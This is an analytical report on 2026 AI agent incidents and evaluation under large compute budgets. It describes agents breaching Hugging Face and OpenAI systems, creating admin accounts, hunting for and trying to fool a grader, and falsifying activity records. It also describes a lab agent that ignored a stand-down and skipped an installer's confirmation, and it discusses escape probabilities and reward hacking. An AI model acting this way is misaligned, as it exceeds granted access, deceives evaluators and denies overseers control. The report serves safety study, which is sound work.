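Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's evaluations were still running, and on 19 July agents using a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, regained administrator access and took control of some of OpenAI's infrastructure. Alerts that day led to an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

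OpenAI began containment that day. It blocked ExploitGym, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and cut the research machines' network access. It has since restricted that access more permanently. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down every job using the research model's family. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI believes that its current monitoring, in which AI systems read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but detection wasn't the main problem earlier, because people at the company noticed the activity in May, June and early July and underestimated it. A new rule addresses such misjudgements more directly. The company expects responders to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert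 is false.

### A check that did not exist

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend a total of six days at its offices studying the agents' behaviour. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved used the research model and about 5 percent used GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more restricted form. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent took part.

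METR concluded that most of the agents were looking for ways to fool the grader, whereas OpenAI describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a flag. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without using the flaw. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them therefore tried to find out how the grader worked and how to fool it, hoping that Hugging Face held clues. As METR understands it, OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

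The tasks discussed on the board support the training explanation. OpenAI reports that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22 percent, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. Part of that gap may exist because agents that worked for longer were more likely to find and join the board. Even so, if the usefulness of extra access had been enough to bring agents to the board, more agents with solvable tasks should have joined.

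Instrumental convergence has some support too. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as seeking access to the grader or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, but hoped to find something useful. That is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom described, though these agents were already blocked on a task when they started looking.

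Their attitude to shutdown fits the theory less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs so that others could learn from the results, and some pressed others to volunteer. Some volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing and so had little to lose, but they also wrote about helping their peers. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, and this training probably explains more of their behaviour than any general logic of self-preservation does.

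The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried. Thorstad is right that an agent can have values that compete with its wish for resources, but in this case such values appeared in the agents' reasoning and seldom changed what they did.

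Some agents also learned to falsify parts of their own activity records, and METR found small tests of this in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The agents' stated purpose was to trick the automated grader, and METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding anything from people.

### An ambiguous word in an ordinary lab

An agent can also exceed its permissions when it has not been given a hacking test or an impossible task. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a university lab that ran six AI agents for its daily work. The main agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had unrestricted command-line access, so it could install software. A second agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

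The main agent recommended "immediate installation" of a tool for software developers. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown a need for it. The researcher in charge agreed to wait, and the main agent acknowledged a message telling it to stand down.

Six hours later the investigator forwarded the main agent a social media thread about the same tool and asked for any insights. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The investigator, who was mixing Spanish and English, replied "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and began immediately.

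When the installer stopped to ask for confirmation, the agent reran it in a way that skipped the question. This added 107 components and overwrote the registry of the agent's 17 existing skills. The agent then installed a system-wide package, tried and failed to set up a login for it, and finally attempted a command that needed administrator rights, which the machine blocked. The sequence took about 12 minutes. The agent stopped when the investigator asked what it was installing and told it to stop.

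One of the agent's instructions told it to ask first about anything uncertain, while another told it to "be resourceful before asking". No software enforced the instruction to stand down. Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the general encouragement outweighed the specific ban once the thread had brought the tool back to the agent's attention, though they offer this as a description of one case, not a proven mechanism. The agent had worked with the same access for about two weeks with no comparable incident on record, so the access alone doesn't explain the incident.

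Each time the agent met an obstacle, it tried something more powerful when it could have gone back to the investigator, though why it did so is less clear. This resembles the habit that OpenAI found in its training runs, but it appeared in another company's model during routine office work. About 18 hours later, the second agent found and removed the system-wide package, but it missed the 107 components and the damaged registry, which were found only in a forensic review days after the incident.

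### When the internet was open on purpose

In AISI's cyber test, the agents had no network limit to get past. AISI counted 19 separate unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, which is a much smaller share of runs. The difference between the models is less reliable than it looks, because most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left on a public site.

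Blocked tasks contributed here too. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But AISI says agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions needed to solve it as intended. An impossible task therefore seems to make this behaviour more likely, but it isn't necessary for it.

No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox, perhaps because they already had access to the open internet and so had no reason to. If so, their behaviour is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a tighter limit.

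AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity by flagging unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. This differed considerably from OpenAI's response on 27 June, although AISI's agents had by then been acting on the live internet for up to three days.

### What the records can show about motive

The hacking tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran without the filters that normally block misuse, so their rates don't carry over to released products. OpenAI found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but an effect that large is probably real. Still, the missing filters don't explain why a model looked for a way round in the first place,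 and the lab's agent escalated during ordinary work.

Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from what they wrote while working. Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 showed how misleading that can be, so the motives that METR counted may also be wrong. A much better test would be to replay the OpenAI runs with one thing changed, such as telling an agent that nobody will read its transcript. METR couldn't do this with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and removed access even for its own researchers.

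OpenAI also limited METR's study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence that training rewarded it comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

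The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Agents using the same model had joined the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that its AI analysts misled it. METR noticed the analysts adopting the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which could make the agents' reasons look better than they were. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the findings about motives, because METR could trace messages on the board back to the runs that produced them.

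Within those limits, the hacking agents appear to have gathered access to finish or fake an assigned task, or to help other agents do so. AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own agents. None of these investigations found an agent collecting resources for a long-term purpose of its own. ROME might be an exception, since nobody has identified a task that its mining served, but too little has been published about it to tell. A more direct test of instrumental convergence would be to give a model a task it can easily finish, leave spare credentials within its reach, and count how often it takes them.

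## What changes when an AI system gets more compute than it was tested with

A test of an AI agent usually ends when the agent reaches a set limit on tokens or actions. If a wrong setting or the agent itself later removes that limit, the test result may no longer describe what the agent can do, even though the model hasn't changed. How misleading the result becomes depends on how the agent uses the extra compute.

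### Reasoning longer, trying again, working together

An agent can use extra compute in three ways. It can reason for longer within one attempt, writing out more steps and checking them. It can make many separate attempts at the same task. Several copies of it can also work together, dividing up the task or reviewing each other's work, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did across separate runs.

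*Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared versions of all three on 15 hard programming tasks, using the model Claude Sonnet 4 and giving each method the same number of tokens. With 5,000 tokens, longer reasoning alone solved 73 percent of the tasks, and picking the best of several attempts solved 78 percent. A single agent that kept revising its work in response to feedback solved 93 percent. A pair of agents, one proposing solutions and the other reviewing them, solved 91 percent, and the difference from the single agent is within noise. With 20,000 tokens, both feedback methods solved nearly everything, while the other two levelled off well below that.

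With only 1,000 tokens, however, picking the best of several attempts worked best, solving 80 percent, while the feedback methods solved about 60 percent. Someone who tested only at that budget would have badly underestimated the feedback methods. An agent with network access gets plenty of feedback, because it can see whether a password works.

### How performance rises with the budget

Hacking exercises offer the same kind of feedback and have produced some of the clearest gains. In early 2026 AISI and Irregular, which also builds exercises for Anthropic, ran some of their private cyber tests with unusually large token limits. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token limit, so each doubling added about the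 same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI warns, with a hypothetical example, that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect in time horizons. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task it has an 80 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour estimate is less reliable than the 2-hour one, because AISI said in May that the longest task in this set was 12 hours long. Unless it has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. Two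 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, already completed nearly all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens, which leaves little room to measure what more compute would add.

Part of the gain comes from long tasks needing more tokens, just as a book takes a person longer to write than a letter. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from the case where extra compute makes a model better at a task of fixed size. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose almost in proportion to the time a person would take, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tight cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and lifting it may reveal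 an ability the model already had.

The gains vary much more outside hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual on five public tests. The gains below are averages over the six models, measured from the top of the usual token range.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
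|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests had the smallest increases in budget, so their small gains partly reflect where the comparison starts. AISI reports a gain of about 25 percent on the same two tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench is a better example of a flat curve, since scores barely rose with a budget more than 600 times as large. The averages also hide large differences between models, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 problems. On AISI's cyber tasks, which McFadyen and colleagues analysed separately,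 all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. If so, the tasks where it helps most include those that people would least want an agent to get better at without their noticing.

Performance sometimes falls as a model uses more compute. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* presents tasks on which leading reasoning models did worse as they reasoned for longer. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that, in every group he examined, scores on several public tests levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens. He was comparing different models, though, and a weak model that writes at great length would produce the same pattern.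 In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, for example, GLM-5.3 used about three times as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra but scored 0.48 to Astra's 0.75.

Ruiloba Portilla also found that the token budget at which scores peak has generally grown over time, so a limit that made no difference to last year's model may matter for this year's. On one science test, models needed about 14 times as many tokens to match models trained with ten times as much compute. On a task like that, accidentally giving a model a much larger token budget has an effect similar to replacing it with a bigger, untested model.

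### Rare events over many attempts

More attempts can turn a rare event into a near certainty. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a probability p of finding a way out of its sandbox. The chance that it fails once is 1 - p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 - p) multiplied by itself k times, or (1 - p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

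1 - (1 - p)^k.

With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one escape is about 9.5 percent in 100 attempts, 63 percent in 1,000 and over 99.9 percent in 10,000. A tester who runs the agent 100 times therefore has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no escape. If a mistyped quota then lets the agent make 10,000 attempts, an escape is almost certain, even though the model hasn't changed and the tester did nothing wrong. The tester would have needed about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one escape.

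Real attempts are seldom independent. If one attempt fails because the sandbox has no flaw that the agent can find, the next will fail for the same reason. Suppose one sandbox in ten has a flaw that the agent finds on 1 percent of attempts, and the other nine have none. The average chance per attempt is still 0.001, but after 10,000 attempts the chance of an escape from a randomly chosen sandbox is only about 10 percent, because the agent can never escape from the other nine. Whenever the chance varies from case to case, applying the formula to the average overstates the chance of at least one success.

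AlphaCode, a program-writing system from 2022, shows how much the assumption that all problems are equally hard can overstate the gains from extra tries. In a review of ways to score agents, METR (2026) quotes figures showing that AlphaCode solved almost none of its problems on the first try, over 15 percent with 1,000 tries and over 30 percent with a million. If every problem had been equally hard, a system that solved 15 percent in 1,000 tries would have solved nearly all of them in a million. Most of the problems must have been far harder for AlphaCode than the average suggests.

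Attempts within a single run are even more alike. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit any number of answers without telling them which were right. On the mathematics, medical and SWE-Bench Pro tests, 92 to 100 percent of these runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens.

Making several fresh attempts helps more on some tasks than others. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten separate runs instead of using it all on one, the chance of at least one correct answer on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5 to 65 percent, and three of the newer models did worse than with one long run. Problems like those in FrontierMath seem to need one sustained effort more than fresh attempts.

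Correlation between attempts can also raise the chance of at least one escape above what the formula gives. The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't help later ones, but later agents in AISI's July test built on an earlier one's work. When agents can pass on partial progress, p rises from one attempt to the next.

### Choosing the best of many outputs

Making many attempts only helps if something can pick out the good ones. METR's review quotes research from 2024 in which the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as models made more attempts. But without an automatic check, the usual methods of choosing among the answers stopped improving after several hundred attempts. An agent attempting a break-in can detect when it has succeeded, but an essay or a piece of advice needs a separate check. Developers often use a reward model for this, a second model trained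 to predict how people would rate an output.

The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, in which the system produces n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n moves the system's behaviour further from the model's ordinary behaviour. Researchers measure this shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two patterns of behaviour are identical and grows as they become more different. Its unit here is the nat, a unit of information based on natural logarithms.

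The size of the shift follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible outputs by score, and let u be the fraction that score below a given output. For one ordinary output, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, values near 1 are more likely, and the probability density is n·u^(n-1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, which is ln n + (n - 1) times the average of ln u. That average is -1/n, so the shift is

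ln n - (n - 1)/n nats.

The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model can only answer heads or tails, each half the time, choosing the best of n answers shifts its behaviour by at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, however large n is. For long texts, where the same output rarely comes up twice, the formula is nearly exact as long as n isn't too large.

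The reward model's score only approximates quality. With a few outputs to choose from, the top scorer is usually a good one, but as the number grows into the thousands, it's increasingly likely to be one that the reward model has overrated. This is called over-optimisation, and it's a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic demonstration that extra compute can make a system's outputs worse. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the humans and trained smaller models to imitate its judgements. They then generated several outputs for each prompt and selected the one that a small model scored highest. As the number of outputs to choose from grew, the selected output's true quality,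 as measured by the large model, rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

True quality followed the curve d(α - βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The team fitted the curve to data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up to n = 60,000. According to this curve, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, reaching that point takes a very large increase in n. If quality peaked at n = 100, the system would have to choose from about 5 million outputs to lose the whole gain.

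Newer results show that the fall can come much sooner. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a small open model on questions with known answers, so they could measure quality directly. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3 percent to 71.5 percent at n = 512. On a set of harder reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent. They then subtracted a penalty from the score of any output that looked unlike the model's typical ones, since a reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar material. With the penalty, accuracy on the school problems peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at n = 512. On the harder problems, it still fell from 18.5 percent to 11 percent. Using the penalty alone, without the reward model, worked better there, which suggests the reward model was already unreliable on those problems.

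As selection gets stronger, quality can rise and then fall, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possibilities: it can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall before it rises. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n, with the right n, is as good as any method can be by one common measure, how often people would prefer its output to a competitor's. An operator who has found the right n has good reason to use it, but a configuration error could replace it with a much larger one.

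A better judge also helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained against a weak AI judge soon earned much higher marks from it, while marks from a panel of stronger judges rose much less and then levelled off. When the models trained against a stronger judge, the two sets of marks stayed close. This experiment added training rather than attempts, but in both cases the gap grows because the system gets better at satisfying a judge that stays the same.

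### Whether more compute makes agents behave worse

Best-of-n selection can pick bad outputs even if the model has no tendency to exploit anything. The evidence is weaker for a separate claim, that a single agent is more likely to cheat when it has more compute.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on eight tasks where they could score well by doing something the user didn't want, such as inventing a summary of an article when the file was empty. All six models compared at low and high reasoning effort cheated in this way more often at high effort. But for three of the six the difference was within the margin of error, and every model cheated less on at least one task when it reasoned more. Two Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. Longer reasoning probably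 makes this kind of cheating slightly more common, but not reliably.

Longer tasks seem to have a bigger effect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave agents chains of linked steps and found little cheating on chains of one or two steps, somewhat more on chains of three or four, and a sharp rise at five. The fifth step was also the first graded by criteria the agents couldn't check, so the rise may be due more to hidden grading than to length. OpenAI's agents similarly went looking for a grader they couldn't see.

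### Designing for a jump in power

Some researchers argue that a safe design should not depend on the system staying within any particular level of ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the omnipotence test. The test, described in Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, is to consider what an AI system would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If it would do something terrible, then only a lack of knowledge or power is holding it back, and its designers should treat that as a bug.

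The page compares this to a hypothetical fault in NASA's rocket software that would blow up the engines whenever four planets lined up. Engineers would fix it even if no such alignment was due for a century, because a program that fails in one strange case is probably handling some more general case wrongly.

A system passes the test if it either uses unlimited power well, which may be impossible, or fails safely. To make systems fail safely, Yudkowsky proposes that they detect any gain in capability their programmers haven't approved and pause until they have approval, which applies directly to accidental expansion. Programmers who instead watch for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button are assuming that they will have time to react. A related idea is to have the system choose only from kinds of plan that people have approved, so that new options stay unused by default. Physical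 barriers are still useful as a second line of defence in case the design fails.

*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) divides the problem into three parts. A system is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on its being too weak to do harm. A restriction, for example, might work only until the system is clever enough to get round it. A system is robust to scaling down if its safety doesn't depend on its being extremely capable. A design that acts on its predictions of what people would approve of might be safe if those predictions were perfect, but small errors could add up to something nobody wants. A system is robust to relative scale if its safety doesn't depend on its parts being about equally powerful. If one part suggests plans and another looks for faults in them, strengthening only the first may produce plans that exploit the second's blind spots.

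Best-of-n selection against a fixed reward model is an example of failure under relative scale, because a larger n strengthens the search but not the reward model that judges its results. An accidental increase in compute can easily create the same imbalance. If someone raises an agent's token cap tenfold but forgets to raise the monitor's, the monitor must either read ten times as much with the same resources or read only a tenth of the agent's output.

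Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI models from human feedback, objected to part of this in the discussion under Yudkowsky's page. He thought it ambitious to demand that a system stay safe even when one part becomes all-knowing and the others don't. He didn't expect massive differences in power to arise unnoticed in normal operation, so he thought whether to design for them depended on how plausible they were. He answered the objection that nobody can be sure the real difference is small enough by saying that one can state fairly precisely how small it has to be. Yudkowsky replied that a system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or shut down safely. He also asked what would keep Christiano's system safe if the difference did arise. A third participant pointed out that Christiano had said the situation was unlikely but hadn't said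 it was safe.

Christiano's approach is practical for compute. Tokens and running copies are easy to count, so an operator can estimate how large a mistake is plausible and test the system at that size. His confidence that people would notice looks less justified now, because Anthropic and OpenAI took months to recognise their incidents. Those incidents expanded access, though, and a jump in compute should be easier to notice because it shows up on a bill.

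Yudkowsky's pause is also easiest to build for compute. Ordinary software can compare the number of tokens used or copies running with an approved limit and stop the system when it goes over, without relying on the model's judgement. No meter detects a gain in capability from a better method or a useful file left by another agent. In those cases the pause depends on the system recognising its own gain and choosing to stop, which the agents that found open connections in 2026 seldom did. Garrabrant concedes that robustness to scale is very hard to achieve, and that people may have to rely on systems without it and take care not to push them too far.

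### Testing above the planned budget

Being careful before deployment means knowing how a system behaves somewhat beyond its intended limit. A test that stopped at 1,000 actions would have ended before Mythos 5 published its malicious package and before Claude Opus 4.7 turned to a real company in the run Anthropic studied most closely.

A reasonable rule is to test at the largest budget that a plausible mistake could produce. An extra zero multiplies a cap by ten, so a system planned for 5 million tokens per task should also be tested at 50 million. If its performance is still rising at that point, the result is a lower limit on what it can do. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks.

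Such tests are affordable individually but expensive to repeat many times. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, and none cost more than $60. At $10 a run, the 3,000 runs needed for a good chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand event would cost about $30,000 for a single task. AISI is working on ways to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, but a smooth curve of average success may not predict rare behaviour well.

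Running one long test and checking the results at earlier points doesn't fully replace separate tests with shorter limits. As METR points out, an agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day, so its behaviour partway through a long run may differ from its behaviour under a short limit.

The number of tokens alone doesn't define a budget either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends reporting the whole procedure, including how the system searches, when it stops and which judge picks the answer. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report results over a range of budgets and to state whether the model could resubmit answers or learn that they were wrong. Safety findings should also state the number of copies and whether they could communicate. For example, suppose a report states that the agent did not leave its sandbox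 in 3,000 separate runs of up to 50 million tokens each, with no contact between copies. If a limit later fails and an operator discovers 200 copies sharing a folder, the operator will know that the finding no longer applies. They couldn't tell this from a report that said only that the agent did not leave its sandbox.

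## Why errors that cannot be undone call for caution before deployment

However much a developer tests an AI system, some flaws probably remain, and somebody has to decide whether to deploy it despite them. Deployment may be the quickest way to find these flaws if people can undo the damage they cause, but if they can't, one mistake may cost more than the system would ever have earned.

### Trial and error needs survivable errors

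A program that recommends films can learn by trial and error. If it suggests a western and the viewer switches off, it suggests fewer westerns. Learning theorists measure such a program by its regret, the gap between the reward it collected and what the best policy would have collected. A good learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Each mistake loses only a limited amount of reward, so mistakes matter less and less over a long run. For example, if the program tries 1,000 actions once each and loses at most one point each time, those trials reduce its average reward over a million steps by at most 0.001 points per step.

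This reasoning fails if an action's effects cannot be undone. Suppose one of the 1,000 actions loses the learner a point on that step and every later step. A learner that tries it early loses nearly a point per step over the whole run, however well it acts afterwards.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner must choose between two actions without knowing which leads to high reward for ever and which to low reward for ever. It can't test either action without committing to the result permanently. Whatever rule the learner uses, there is a possible world in which it has at least an even chance of ending up with the low reward. So when some actions can't be undone, a learner without outside help or prior knowledge can't guarantee good long-run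 performance.

Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming either that someone resets the learner from time to time or that the learner can always get from any state to any other. A less obvious way to avoid it is to compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, a learner in Hell is doing perfectly well, because nothing it could do there would be better. A sandbox that operators wipe after every test satisfies the reset assumption, but the live internet doesn't.

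Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents whose performance is certain to approach the best still achievable in any environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because it might have missed some rare opportunity. They proved that, as a result, every conceivable event eventually either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. This includes the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself, since an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power to act before that became impossible. The proof assumes that no course of action gives near-maximal reward for ever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring.

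No AI agent in use today comes with such a guarantee, so the theorem doesn't predict that deployed agents will destroy themselves. It does show that trying everything is a bad aim for a learner in a world where some actions are fatal.

### Asking someone who knows

People learn which mushrooms are poisonous by asking somebody rather than by tasting each one. Several researchers have designed learning algorithms that can ask for help in the same way.

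In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a limit on regret in worlds with traps for a learner that occasionally lets an advisor act in its place. The proof covers only worlds with finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero.

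Access to a mentor doesn't help much if the learner asks for help too rarely. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of these probabilities so, as with repeated escape attempts, a small risk on each step makes catastrophe nearly certain over a long run.

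If a learner asks its mentor for help on a share of its steps that shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the situations the learner might face into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a slight risk, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the learner in the others. If there are far more sections than questions, the learner has to guess in most of them. It guesses wrong about half the time, so the slight risks add up.

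The outlook improves under an assumption that Plaut, Zhu and Russell call local generalisation. If the mentor recommends an action in one situation, it is almost as safe in a similar one, and any extra risk is at most proportional to the difference between the situations. They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough to learn when no mistake is fatal. Their algorithm guesses what the mentor would do. It acts on the guess if the mentor has already given that answer for a similar situation, and otherwise it asks. As the run gets longer, the share of steps on which it asks and its total extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor's both go to zero.

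The 2025 paper extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Under similar assumptions, the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, even with infinitely many possible states and no resets.

These results show that safe learning is possible, but they don't provide a usable method. In the 2025 paper, the guaranteed limit on the number of questions grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

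where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, a run of a million steps needs about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. Describing an AI agent's situation takes far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, though an initial stock of data could greatly reduce the number of questions. The algorithm must also see its whole situation and judge perfectly how unfamiliar it is, which no existing method can do. And because the guarantee compares the learner with its mentor, it is worth little if the mentor is careless.

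The agents in the 2026 incidents failed at an earlier stage, because they didn't ask for help. Mythos 5 even explained away the signs that it had reached a real system. A guarantee that depends on the agent asking for help in unfamiliar situations doesn't cover an agent like that.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that has no mentor to ask but can always decline to act. Declining earns zero. Acting means following a policy that works on familiar inputs, and it can earn at most one point but lose any amount. If the inputs are sometimes unfamiliar enough, a learner that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret. Standard methods act this way because they start by trying every option once.

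Liaw and Plaut propose a cautious algorithm that acts only on inputs fairly close to familiar ones, and only where its results so far don't show that acting is harmful. Its average regret goes to zero if the inputs come independently from one fixed source. But if every input is very unfamiliar, there is no safe way to start learning, so the learner can only keep declining to act.

In this model, a learner finds out nothing by declining. A developer that delays deployment is better off than the learner, because it can keep testing the system during the delay.

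### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how economists should value such a delay. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument for a planner who can develop or preserve a piece of land in each of two periods. Development in the first period is irreversible, and at the start of the second the planner learns how much development and preservation are worth. A planner who uses today's average estimates, as if no news were coming, undervalues preserving the land now. The missing amount is the option value of waiting, often called quasi-option value. According to an OECD text on cost-benefit analysis, it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so a planner who cares only about average outcomes should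 count it too.

Now take an AI system that would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if it is sound. There is a 10 percent chance that it has a flaw, in which case deploying it brings no benefit and an irreversible loss of 150. Deploying now is worth

0.9 × 20 - 0.1 × 150 = 3.

That is better than nothing, so a simple cost-benefit analysis would recommend it. But suppose the developer can spend the first period on a test that always catches the flaw. It gives up the first period's benefit, deploys in the second period only if the system is sound, and never suffers the loss. Waiting is worth

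0.9 × 10 = 9.

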